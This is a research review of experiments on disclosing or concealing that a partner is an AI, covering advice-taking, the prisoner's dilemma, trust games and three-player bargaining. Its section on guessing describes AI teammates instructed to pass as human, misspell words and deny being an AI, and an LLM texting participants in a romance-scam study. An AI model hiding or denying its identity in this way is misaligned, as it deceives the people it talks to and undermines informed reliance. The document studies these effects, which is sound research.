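# How concealing or revealing that a partner is an AI changes human reliance on its advice

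## What the experiments vary and how they measure reliance

People take advice from AI systems, bargain with them and share work with them, often through the same text box they would use to talk to a person, and they do not always know which they are dealing with. Disclosure means truthfully telling people that the partner is an AI, and concealment means leaving them unaware of it, either by saying nothing or by falsely claiming that the partner is human. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run experiments since at least the 1990s on how people treat a partner they believe is a machine. Much of that work is about reliance, which is how far a person's decision follows the partner's advice or depends on its work.

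Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, took 100 short pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship may be about to end from an earlier project. People had written half of them, and GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), had written the rest. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation. The researchers told one group of readers that a human had written the text, told a second group that an AI had generated it, and told a third group nothing about the author. All the readers rated how satisfied they would be to receive the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the first two groups read identical texts, an average gap between their ratings can only come from the identity label, which is what the researchers told them about the author.

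### Partner, label and belief

An identity label can be true or false, so it is a separate thing from the partner's actual identity. Crossing the two gives four cells. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, with 641 participants after exclusions, the mean satisfaction ratings came out like this:

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written advice | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| LLM-written advice | 4.13 | 3.91 |

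Only the label changes along each row. Human-written advice scored 0.12 points lower with the AI label, and LLM-written advice scored 0.22 lower. Down each column, where only the text changes, the LLM's advice scored 0.49 points higher than the human-written advice under a human label and 0.39 higher under an AI label. Subtracting one label effect from the other (0.22 − 0.12 = 0.10) shows whether the label matters more for one kind of author. Only the difference between the texts met the strict threshold the researchers had set, p < .01. The label effect did not (p = .038).

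The bottom row is the most relevant to disclosure because it compares an AI that people know about with one that passes as human. The group without a label covers the other form of concealment, which is not saying who gave the advice. That group rated the LLM's advice at 4.08, close to the 4.13 the advice received under a false human label.

Labelling the LLM's advice as AI lowered its score by 0.22, but its wording raised the score by 0.49. As a result, LLM advice labelled AI scored 3.91, which was 0.27 higher than human advice labelled human (3.64). If the researchers had used only true labels, they would have had just these two conditions, and it would have looked as if people respond more favourably to advice once they know that it comes from an AI.

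This confound is common because truthful labels let researchers avoid deceiving participants. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation in a live chat with either an LLM or another participant, and told everyone that the study involved no deception. Participants rated the LLM as far more convincing. But the LLM also wrote 525 words per conversation on average, against 64.5 for the human advisors, and gave reasons for its recommendations much more often. The ratings alone therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the label and how much from the length of the advice. The design shows how people respond to a real chatbot compared with a real stranger, but not how they would respond to the same chatbot if they weren't told it was an AI.

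A simpler alternative to the four cells is to keep one kind of text and vary its label. Jakesch and colleagues, for instance, showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles labeled as either human-written or AI-written. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this kind of design can measure the effect of the label but not the effect of the actual source. If humans wrote every item, every AI label is also false, so we can only guess that a true AI label on AI text would work the same way.

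*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw financial advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community, with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), which covers the same three styles, reports that participants rated the AI-style advice about half a standard deviation higher with an expert label than with no label. Ratings of the expert-style advice changed comparatively little whatever its label. So a label's effect measured on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

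Researchers can randomly assign the partner and the label, but not what participants believe. In the donation study, only 64% of the people who chatted with a human and were truthfully told so believed it. The four cells therefore measure the effect of being told what the partner is, which is smaller than the effect of believing it if some participants do not believe what they are told.

### Two games

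When the partner acts instead of writing, researchers mostly use games with money at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a typical version, both earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more in any single round whatever the partner does, but both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same pair plays many rounds, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices. Researchers usually measure the share of rounds in which a participant cooperates.

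In the trust game, the first player receives, say, 10 dollars and sends any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player then decides how much to return. If the first player sends 6 dollars, the second receives 18. The first player ends up with 13 dollars if the second returns 9, and with 4 if the second returns nothing. The amount sent shows how far the first player is willing to depend on the partner, and the amount returned shows how the second player treats someone who can no longer affect the outcome.

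The two games measure somewhat different things. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants may defect against a partner they believe is a machine because they expect it to defect or because they mind exploiting it less, and the choice is the same either way. The trust game separates these motives better, though not perfectly, since people may also send money out of generosity.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), tested all four combinations of actual partner (human or bot) and labelled partner (human or bot) in a prisoner's dilemma of at least 50 rounds. Of their 698 participants, 170 played with a human labelled as a human, 180 with a human labelled as a bot, 188 with a bot labelled as a bot, and 160 with a bot labelled as a human. The bots ran a learning algorithm called S++.

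Unlike a fixed text, such as a paragraph of relationship advice, a live game partner reacts to the participant. If the bot label leads a participant to defect in round 2, S++ may respond in round 3, and by round 50 the same program may have behaved quite differently towards the two label groups. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues observed this effect in S++'s running estimate of the payoff it can expect, which fell lower when participants knew they were playing a bot. The partner's behaviour is therefore equal across labels only in the first round. For rounds 2 and 3, the researchers accounted for how often the partner had cooperated so far. Averages over the whole game measure the combined effect of the label and the reactions that followed from it.

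### The judge–advisor procedure

The standard procedure for studying numerical advice is the judge–advisor system. The participant (the judge) first makes an estimate alone, for example of the distance between two cities, then sees the advisor's estimate and gives a second one, sometimes with a bonus for accuracy. The procedure suits research on labels because the experimenter can control the number and change only the name attached to it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, did this with 69 people who made forecasts about municipal tasks, attributing controlled numerical advice to a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

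The usual measure of reliance in this procedure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 112 has moved 12 of the 40 units toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 12/40 = 0.30. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they split the difference, and 1 means they adopted it outright. Giving the same number less weight because it is said to come from an algorithm is usually called algorithm aversion, and giving it more weight for that reason is called algorithm appreciation.

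The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 100, advice of 102 and a final estimate of 105, the weight is 2.5, which is not a meaningful measure of how much the advice persuaded the person. If the advice is also 100, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. A participant who then keeps their estimate may trust the advisor completely or not at all. *Belief Revision and Delusions* had to drop 2.33% of answers for this reason, and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* had to drop 0.67%.

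People also sometimes move away from the advice. If the first estimate is again 100 and the advice 140, but the final estimate is 90, the formula gives a weight of −0.25. Studies handle such cases differently. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* moved any weight outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end, so this person would count as having ignored the advice. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* removed such cases, about 3% of 792. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* used absolute distances in both the numerator and the denominator, which turns −0.25 into +0.25, the same weight as for a person who moved toward the advice, from 100 to 110. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* also gives a formula with absolute distances, but it includes a rule to exclude weights below −1, which such a formula cannot produce.

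These cases are too few to overturn an average, but they could still matter for the effect of labels. If the word "AI" makes a few participants move away from an advised number, different labs would record that reaction as indifference, missing data or mild reliance.

Different patterns of individual behavior can also produce the same mean weight. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a mean of 0.3, which is typical for these studies, can come from a person who keeps the first estimate in 70% of trials and fully adopts the advice in the other 30%. When Soll and Larrick plotted individual weights in earlier work, they found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. But when Love and colleagues had 89 participants make a long run of similar visual estimates with advice from a machine, a simple averaging model fit most people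 best. So if a label lowers the mean from 0.40 to 0.30, everyone may have become a little more reserved, or about one person in four may have stopped using the advice while the rest did not change.

The distance between the advice and a person's initial estimate also affects how much weight they give it, though it is not settled how. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* summarises earlier research in which people gave less weight to more distant advice. Love and colleagues cite one study with that result, one with the opposite result and one with no effect. This is a minor problem within a single randomised experiment, as long as the label appears after the first estimate and the advice is equally distant in both groups. Comparing a weight of 0.35 from one experiment with 0.45 from another calls for more caution.

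*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) provides a benchmark for judging the size of effects on this scale. It pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The description was the only factor that predicted the weight after accounting for the others. Age, gender and culture made no difference.

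These figures help in judging the size of an AI label's effect, because an identity label is also a description of the advisor. The weight people give advice differs by 16 percentage points between a poor description of the advisor and an excellent one. A 5-point shift from an AI label would be about a third of that difference, and a 20-point shift would be extraordinary. The pooled studies predate current LLM assistants, so they show how people treat short descriptions of advisors in general and can't be used to predict the effect of AI labels. Averaging two independent estimates is usually more accurate than relying on either one, so 50% is a sensible weight for an advisor about as good as oneself, and most people give less.

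### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

The weight of advice measures how far people shift their answers toward the advice, whether or not they should have. A label that reduces reliance helps when the advice is wrong but hurts when it is right. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

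Measuring this needs questions with a correct answer, and often the answer is a choice between two options. The three steps stay the same. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile and stated their confidence, then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, then predicted again. There is no distance to divide up here, so one counts how often people follow. A simple index of calibrated reliance is:

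index = rate of following right advice − rate of following wrong advice

A person who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong advice scores 100 points. Following both equally often scores 0, and following wrong advice more often than right advice gives a negative score.

The best measure of reliance counts only the cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) explains that if the participant and the AI both chose the right answer from the start, their agreement at the end does not show that the participant relied on the AI. In 20 of the 22 studies it reviews, participants answered once before they saw the advice, so researchers can tell whether the advice contradicted their first answer.

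In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and sorting true headlines from false ones. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time and followed the wrong advice the other 20%. The index is therefore 34 − 20 = 14 points. People were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, and they mostly kept their original answers.

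The index distinguishes a drop in reliance on all advice from a drop in reliance on wrong advice alone, both of which lower average reliance. Suppose people follow 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice when they think a human gave it. If an AI label lowers these rates to 50% and 30%, reliance drops by 20 points, but the index, which is the difference between the two rates, is still 20. People follow less advice but are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the label lowers only the rate for wrong advice, to 30%, the index doubles to 40. People who recommend disclosure as a protection against bad advice would hope for this second result.

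A higher index does not always mean better decisions, however. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of a person with an AI advisor, on the assumption that the two err independently and that the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with:

accuracy = (both right) + (person right, AI wrong) × (1 − rate of following wrong advice) + (person wrong, AI right) × (rate of following right advice)

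The first bracket is the share of questions that both get right at the start, and the other two are the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose the person alone is right 60% of the time and the AI 90%. Both are then right on 54% of questions, only the person on 6%, and only the AI on 36%. Somebody who always follows the AI has an index of 0 and an accuracy of 54 + 36 = 90%. Somebody with the observed rates of 34% and 20% has a better index, 14, but an accuracy of only about 71%, because they often reject advice from an AI that is usually right. The index measures how well people tell good advice from bad, so we also need to know the advisor's accuracy to judge whether a drop in reliance did harm.

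A related measure compares reliance on advisors with different records. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with LLM assistants that argued for either the right answer (helpful) or the wrong one (unhelpful). When people were told the correct answer after each conversation, they followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%, a gap of 46 points. Without this feedback, they followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two kinds as equally persuasive in that condition. The gap resembles the index but differs from it, because an assistant with a perfect record could still argue for a false answer in the last conversation.

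### Stated trust, stated preference and behaviour

Many experiments measure stated trust or stated preference without having participants make any decisions. Stated trust is an attitude that participants report on a scale, and stated preference is the advisor they say they would choose. There is a fair amount of evidence against treating either as a substitute for behaviour.

People's preference for an adviser can differ from their judgement of the advice. In an experiment by Osborne and Bailey, described by Festor and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT's advice above human advice even on subjects such as relationships, where they had said beforehand that they would prefer a human. Trust can also differ from use. Love and colleagues cite work in which participants' reported trust in a chatbot differed so much from what they did with its answers that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance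 paradox". Raees and Papangelis note that a person may distrust a system and still have to depend on it.

The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues shows how far apart the outcomes can be. Participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. They rated the LLM advisors as more trustworthy than the human ones by 0.92 standard deviations, a very large gap for this kind of research. They then gave £25.8 on average after talking to an LLM and £28.3 after talking to a human, and the difference was not statistically significant. (The "prefer" in the title refers to ratings, since chance decided who got which advisor.)

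That null result also calls for some care. When the advisors suggested an amount, the LLMs suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9. Because these amounts were so close, we would expect similar donations even if participants gave the two kinds of advisor quite different weight.

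## Whether people notice, believe or guess the partner's identity

An identity label can change a decision only if the person notices and believes it. Concealment fails if people work out that the partner is an AI. To learn whether participants noticed and believed a label, researchers have to ask them, usually at the end of the study, with a question called a manipulation check.

### Guessing

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, tested whether people can pick out AI teammates when nobody has mentioned AI. They placed 905 participants in teams of three people, two people and one AI, or one person and two AIs. Each team chatted by text for 10 minutes to rank salvaged items by their usefulness after a crash landing in the cold, decide whom a self-driving car should save, or invent a film plot. Everyone, human or AI, went by Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

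The researchers took some trouble to make the AIs pass as people. They told them to write no more than 20 words at a time, in casual language with occasional spelling mistakes, and to deny being an AI if anyone asked. The software checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted a message only half of the time, which made the AIs' timing irregular. Afterwards the participants judged each teammate:

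| | Called AI | Called human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammates (855 judgements) | 30.8% | 52.4% | 16.8% |
| Human teammates (887 judgements) | 27.6% | 55.8% | 16.6% |

Participants called a teammate an AI 508 times and were right 263 times (52%). AIs made up 49% of the teammates they judged, so these guesses were barely more accurate than chance.

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, report that people called 31.7% of AI teammates AI (the hit rate) and 27.6% of human teammates AI (the false alarm rate). The data almost certainly come from the same experiment as the first paper, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Both start from 905 participants and report 887 judgements of human teammates, including 245 answers of "AI" and 147 of "not sure". The later paper has 170 fewer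 judgements of AI teammates, which is two each for 85 people. That is close to the 90 people the first paper lists in teams whose two AIs had different personalities, which the later paper leaves out.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity, d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = z(0.317) − z(0.276) ≈ −0.477 + 0.594 ≈ 0.12

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. Chance performance gives a d′ of 0, and so does calling every teammate an AI, because false alarms rise along with hits. A person who correctly identified 84% of the AIs and mistook 16% of the humans for AIs would score about 2. With equal numbers of humans and AIs and no bias toward either answer, a d′ of 0.12 means being right about 52% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257, which includes 0. Dropping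 the "not sure" answers raises the hit rate to about 0.38 and the false-alarm rate to about 0.33, but leaves d′ at 0.12.

The chats contained enough information to tell AI teammates from human ones. In teams with two humans and one AI, a statistical model of the teammates' wording and timing identified the AI 95% of the time, where chance would be 33%. People relied on cues that misled them. They were less likely to suspect that a teammate was an AI if the teammate wrote conversationally or replied slowly. But the AIs wrote more conversationally than the humans, and across all the teams they also took longer to reply, other cues being equal.

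This result applies to AIs instructed to pass as human, in short chats with people who had no particular reason to be suspicious. A chatbot that writes in its usual way is much easier to recognise. In the reasoning-question experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of people with an LLM advisor identified it as an AI. The LLM advisors' messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' messages.

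People may also fail to suspect an AI that they could identify if somebody raised the possibility. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, describes an experiment in which participants texted with a human and an LLM for seven days. Some briefly doubted that the LLM was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them concluded that it was. When the researchers told participants that one of the two partners was an LLM, 20 of 22 picked the right one, where guessing would give about 11. This is consistent with the near-chance results from the team chats, because choosing between two partners when one is certainly an AI is easier than judging each teammate separately. It also means that a question at the end of a study can measure what people work out once asked, which may differ from what they believed during the conversation.

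### The effects of teammates that people failed to identify

The AI teammates still affected the teams. Yan and colleagues gave each AI one of two personas. The supportive persona praised ideas, invited others to contribute and disagreed gently. The contrarian persona questioned suggestions, interrupted agreement and was sometimes dismissive. Participants then rated psychological safety, the sense that people can speak up or take a risk in a team without suffering for it. Two raters who didn't know which teams included AIs scored the quality of the discussions.

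Teams with one contrarian AI scored 0.67 standard deviations lower than all-human teams on psychological safety and 0.86 lower on discussion quality. Teams with one supportive AI scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than all-human teams on discussion quality and did not differ significantly on psychological safety. Strictly, these figures describe only the film-plot task, because the statistical model lets the effects vary by task and uses that task as its baseline, though Yan and colleagues present them as general effects of the personas. The raters also scored whole transcripts, including the AIs' own messages, so part of the change in discussion quality may reflect what the AI wrote rather than how the humans behaved.

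In the survival task, which has an expert answer, people who had worked with one human and one contrarian AI improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people from all-human teams.

The main effects remained after Yan and colleagues adjusted for how accurately each participant had identified their teammates as human or AI. Accuracy did not detectably change how the AIs' personas, supportive or contrarian, affected discussion quality. It did change the size of the personas' effect on psychological safety, but safety was higher with supportive AIs than with contrarian ones at every level of accuracy.

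We can't learn much from these adjustments about people who know that a teammate is an AI. Each participant judged only two teammates, and participants overall did barely better than chance, so many of those with high accuracy were probably lucky. Yan and colleagues conclude that disclosure alone is insufficient, but they didn't tell any team about its AI members before the discussion. Their experiment shows that a concealed AI can change how a team works. They would have needed a group that knew about the AI to measure how much of that change disclosure would remove.

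### Noticing

Disclosure can fail because people overlook the label. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all the texts, and a nutritional scientist had checked them. Of the readers, 383 saw a line directly below the text that read, "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The other 391 saw no source.

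Only 159 of the 383 (41.5%) later recalled that the text had mentioned any source, and 135 (35.2%) named ChatGPT or AI. Of the readers shown no source, 6.9% said there had been one. All participants had passed two attention checks, so clicking through without reading doesn't fully explain the low recall. The question came after readers had rated the text and drafted a WhatsApp message about it, so some may have noticed the label and then forgotten it.

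Participants also rarely passed the label on. Of the 569 who wrote a proper message to a friend about what they had read, 17 (3%) mentioned AI. About half of the participants had never seen the label, so the rate among those who had was higher, but still very low.

Inattention dilutes the measured effect of a label. Suppose that an AI label lowers trust by 0.5 points among readers who notice it and changes nothing for the rest. If 42% notice it, the average change is:

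0.42 × 0.5 + 0.58 × 0 = 0.21 points

An experiment large enough to detect a shift of 0.5 points can easily miss one of 0.21. Detecting the smaller shift with the same reliability would require between five and six times as many participants, because the number needed grows with the square of the ratio between the two shifts (0.5/0.21).

The German results may be an example. Average trust, on a 7-point scale, was 5.38 without the label and 5.21 with it, a difference of 0.17 that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .061). It became significant (p = .030) when König and colleagues added back 54 people who had said their answers shouldn't be used. Dividing 0.17 by the 41.5% who recalled a source gives an effect of about 0.41 points on those readers, and dividing by the 35.2% who named AI gives 0.48. The small average difference could therefore reflect a noticeable loss of trust among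 the readers who took in the label, or no loss at all, since its confidence interval just includes zero.

This division assumes that the label had no effect on anyone who failed to recall it, which there is some reason to doubt. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed an experiment that gave people tips for spotting false news and then asked three comprehension questions. About 82% answered each question correctly, but only 66% got all three right. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66% had taken in the tips, so dividing the average effect by 0.66 would exaggerate the tips' effect on those people. Similarly, some readers in Germany might have noticed the word "ChatGPT", trusted the text a little less, and later forgotten the label. It would then have affected more than 42% of readers, and the average effect on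 them would be smaller than 0.41 points.

### Believing

People who notice a label may still reject it, and they now seem to doubt human labels more than AI labels. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, everyone who chatted with the LLM believed it was an LLM, but only 64% of those who chatted with a human believed their partner was human. Even without a label, 53% of the people advised by a human in the experiment by Jones and colleagues thought their advisor was an AI. At least some people act on AI labels, even false ones. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) found in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* that, in groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled as human, although every player was human.

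The likely reason is that people now know a chatbot can write like a person. A friendly, fluent message used to be good evidence of a human partner, but now it fits an AI label just as well, so it is no reason to doubt that label. Anything that seems a little off, however, such as a very quick reply or a generic phrase, counts against a human label. Participants in online studies may also expect researchers to use bots, because a bot is cheaper and easier to schedule than a second participant. Even without labels, participants in the team chats took more than a quarter of their human teammates for AIs.

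The donation experiment can't isolate the effect of the labels, because each label belonged to a different partner and the LLM's long, well-argued messages made its label more believable. A proper test would use the same partner under both labels and ask every participant the same question.

A human label can still convince people in a controlled setting. In *A funny companion* (2025), a laboratory study of brain activity during joke reading, 63 participants correctly reported whether the researchers had told them the jokes came from a human or an AI. Participants saw a message that their partner was typing, then a picture of a person or an AI companion. They read the jokes in a fixed sequence, which is a much weaker test of a cover story than a live conversation. The researchers asked them both to recall the joke-teller's identity and to say what they believed, so some answers may simply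 repeat the instructions.

Disbelief weakens the effect of a label much as inattention does, but people can disbelieve either the AI label or the human label. The size of the effect depends on the difference between the two groups in the share who think they are dealing with an AI. If everyone believes the AI label and 36% of the other group reject the human label, that difference is 100 − 36 = 64 percentage points. If believing the partner is an AI would change someone's rating by 0.5 points, the average ratings under the two labels then differ by 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 points. As human labels become harder to believe, experiments will find smaller label effects even if people's attitudes to AI stay the same.

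### Sorting people by what they believed

Analysing only the participants who noticed or believed the label is a risky way to solve these problems, because only the label was assigned at random. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that selecting participants by, or adjusting for, anything the treatment could have influenced can distort the estimate of the treatment's effect.

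The beliefs people report after a conversation depend partly on how it went. Suppose 100 people get advice from a partner labeled as human. Half have a conversation that goes well and follow the advice 60% of the time, while the other half have one that goes badly and follow it 40% of the time. Suppose also that people's beliefs about the partner don't affect whether they follow its advice, but that 80% of the first half and 40% of the second end up believing the partner is human.

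The 60 believers, 40 from good conversations and 20 from bad ones, follow the advice (40 × 60% + 20 × 40%) / 60 = 53% of the time. The 40 doubters, 10 from good conversations and 30 from bad ones, follow it (10 × 60% + 30 × 40%) / 40 = 45% of the time. Belief seems to raise reliance by 8 points, although it has no effect in this example.

Excluding participants who doubt the label would also bias the comparison between labels. Suppose everyone believes the AI label and conversations go equally well in both groups. The AI-label group keeps all its members, who follow the advice 50% of the time, while the human-label group keeps only its believers, who follow it 53% of the time. The 3-point gap comes entirely from removing people whose conversations had gone badly, but it would look like algorithm aversion.

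The team chats suggest that beliefs form in roughly this way. Yan and colleagues found that participants' guesses about their teammates' identities were almost unrelated to the teammates' actual identities but modestly related to how trustworthy and human the teammates had seemed. Participants gave their answers at the end of the chat, so the answers can't show whether people trusted a teammate less because they suspected an AI or suspected an AI because they already disliked the teammate.

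Comparing people who noticed a label with people who didn't causes similar problems, as the German nutrition study shows. In the randomised comparison, readers who received the label were about as willing to share the information (3.65 on a 7-point scale) as readers who didn't (3.61). Among those who received it, readers who identified AI as the source were less willing to share (3.34) than readers who didn't (3.83). This gap may not be an effect of awareness, because the two groups differed from the start. Those who identified AI had more years of education and knew more about nutrition. Those who didn't identify AI also scored 0.22 points higher than readers who saw no label, although a label that people overlook should have little effect on them. Chance may account for some of that difference.

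Analyzing only the believers can still serve as a rough check. Maier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with only the participants who believed that their human advisor was human, and got nearly the same results. This makes disbelief a less likely explanation for their findings, but the believers weren't a random sample of the participants who had talked to a human.

Asking about AI before or during the conversation would put the idea into people's heads, which is a serious problem when the experiment is about concealment. Nakamura and Imai propose a statistical way around this that keeps everyone in the analysis. It uses at least three separate checks to estimate the effect among people whom the treatment reached. The checks can be imperfect, but their errors must be unrelated to one another after accounting for people's background characteristics and whether the treatment reached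 them. The method also assumes that the treatment has no average effect on people it didn't reach. For a label, researchers might ask participants who wrote the text, whether the instructions mentioned AI, and what they would tell a friend about the source. König and colleagues, like Maier and colleagues, relied on a single question about the source, so the safest estimate from their data is still the comparison between everyone who got one label and everyone who got the other.

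## How an AI label changes cooperation and bargaining

In economic games, people usually cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine. Much of the argument that disclosure has drawbacks rests on one experiment showing this effect. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with human and bot partners, who were labeled sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely. Across both labels, the 698 participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. Revealing that a partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points.

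The researchers drew the four combinations of partner and label as curves over 50 rounds and did not print an average for each. We can work out rough averages from the published totals and group sizes if we assume that a bot label also cost human partners ten points:

| | Human label | Bot label |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | about 46% | about 36% |
| Bot partner | about 51% | about 41% |

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that a bot that passed as human got more cooperation than a human did, but got less when people knew it was a bot. They called this a tradeoff between transparency and efficiency, with efficiency meaning how much cooperation a partner gets.

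Cooperation between two humans declined over the 50 rounds. The bots used S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. People's cooperation with them stayed roughly constant, but at a lower level when people knew they were playing a bot. Cooperation with openly labelled bots eventually matched that between humans, but only because cooperation between humans had fallen.

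The label had no significant effect in round 1, before anyone had seen the partner move. In round 2, the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times higher with a human label than with a bot label, after accounting for the partner's move in round 1. The gap did not close with experience. In Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*, Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, said, "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice."

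That probably goes too far, because S++ reacts to how people play. The program becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation again as its payoff estimate falls, so people who knew they were playing a bot may well have faced a less cooperative partner as the game went on. Their early wariness may have helped make the program less cooperative, which then kept them wary.

A simple warning about the bias did not help. Before playing an openly labelled bot, another 190 participants read that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. They cooperated about as much as people who had not read this.

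The experiment ran from December 2017 to January 2018, before today's LLM assistants, and S++ could only choose between cooperating and defecting. *Human-Machine Interactions*, a summary for the public from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, suggested that help desks run by bots might work faster if the bots posed as humans, but nobody in the experiment was seeking help. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 126 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, an LLM they could chat with, and found high cooperation. They varied how often people could chat, not the label, so we can't tell whether people would have cooperated even more if the same chatbot had been labeled human.

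A partner whose behaviour doesn't depend on the participant's avoids the feedback problem with S++. Liefooghe, Min and Aarts (2023), in *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms*, used such a partner in a trust game with 101 people. Each participant and the partner took turns deciding whether to trust and whether to honour trust. The partner was always the same program, which honoured trust at random, 75% of the time in one block of 64 rounds and 25% in the other.

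The researchers told one group that the opponent was the experimenter, whom they met on a video call. They told a second group that it was an algorithm, with no call. A third group heard that it was an algorithm but also met the experimenter, who had supposedly programmed it and would stay online. Participants trusted the supposed human 43% of the time, the algorithm alone 23%, and the algorithm with the experimenter present 30%. The 30% rate did not differ significantly from either of the others.

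Trust also fell faster over the rounds against the algorithm alone than against the supposed human, although the program behaved identically. With the experimenter online, the decline was closer to that in the human group, but this improvement narrowly missed significance in the main analysis of trust (p = .06). The evidence is fairly thin because each group had 32 to 35 people, the points were worth nothing, and the overall gap between the supposed human and the algorithm disappeared in two of the three reanalyses. People may also have behaved better with the experimenter online because they felt watched, which would be weak evidence of trust in the algorithm.

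### Bargaining among three players

Godazgar and colleagues ran a bargaining game with 2,234 participants in which players could leave someone out, which isn't possible in a two-player game. Groups of three had up to 120 seconds to divide 12 points. Any two players could settle the division by holding the same proposal for ten seconds, and the third could join them. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start and lost value steadily, so delay reduced what everyone could earn. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and one round picked at random decided each player's bonus.

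Every player was human. Players saw a human or AI label on each opponent but never learned their own, so those labelled AI had no reason to bargain differently except in response to how others treated them. In groups with both labels, the results per round were:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Part of the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
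| Earnings when part of the agreement | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI lost this 18% partly because others left them out and partly because they got less when they were in. Godazgar and colleagues separated the two by changing one factor at a time and holding the other at its average:

loss from exclusion = (0.882 − 0.835) × (£0.996 + £0.873) / 2 ≈ £0.044

loss from worse terms = (£0.996 − £0.873) × (0.882 + 0.835) / 2 ≈ £0.106

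Exclusion therefore accounts for 29% of the £0.150 total and worse terms for 71%. (The total differs slightly from the gap in the table because it weights every round equally instead of every person.) This split can't show what would have happened if nobody had been excluded, because the deals people join result from the bargaining.

Players offered AI-labelled opponents worse terms from the first proposal. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.33 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.39 to the AI-labelled one. Players who were labelled AI without knowing it offered 3.23 and 2.58 points, respectively.

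Even when all three players agreed on a split, those labelled AI earned about £0.117 less. The last player to accept received about 2.6 points less than the first. But players labelled AI were not clearly more likely to accept last, and a gap of about half a point remained after accounting for the order in which players accepted. A regulator who checked only whether people represented by AI took part in decisions would miss most of this loss. In an earlier experiment with the same game, by contrast, women earned less than men mainly because others left them out.

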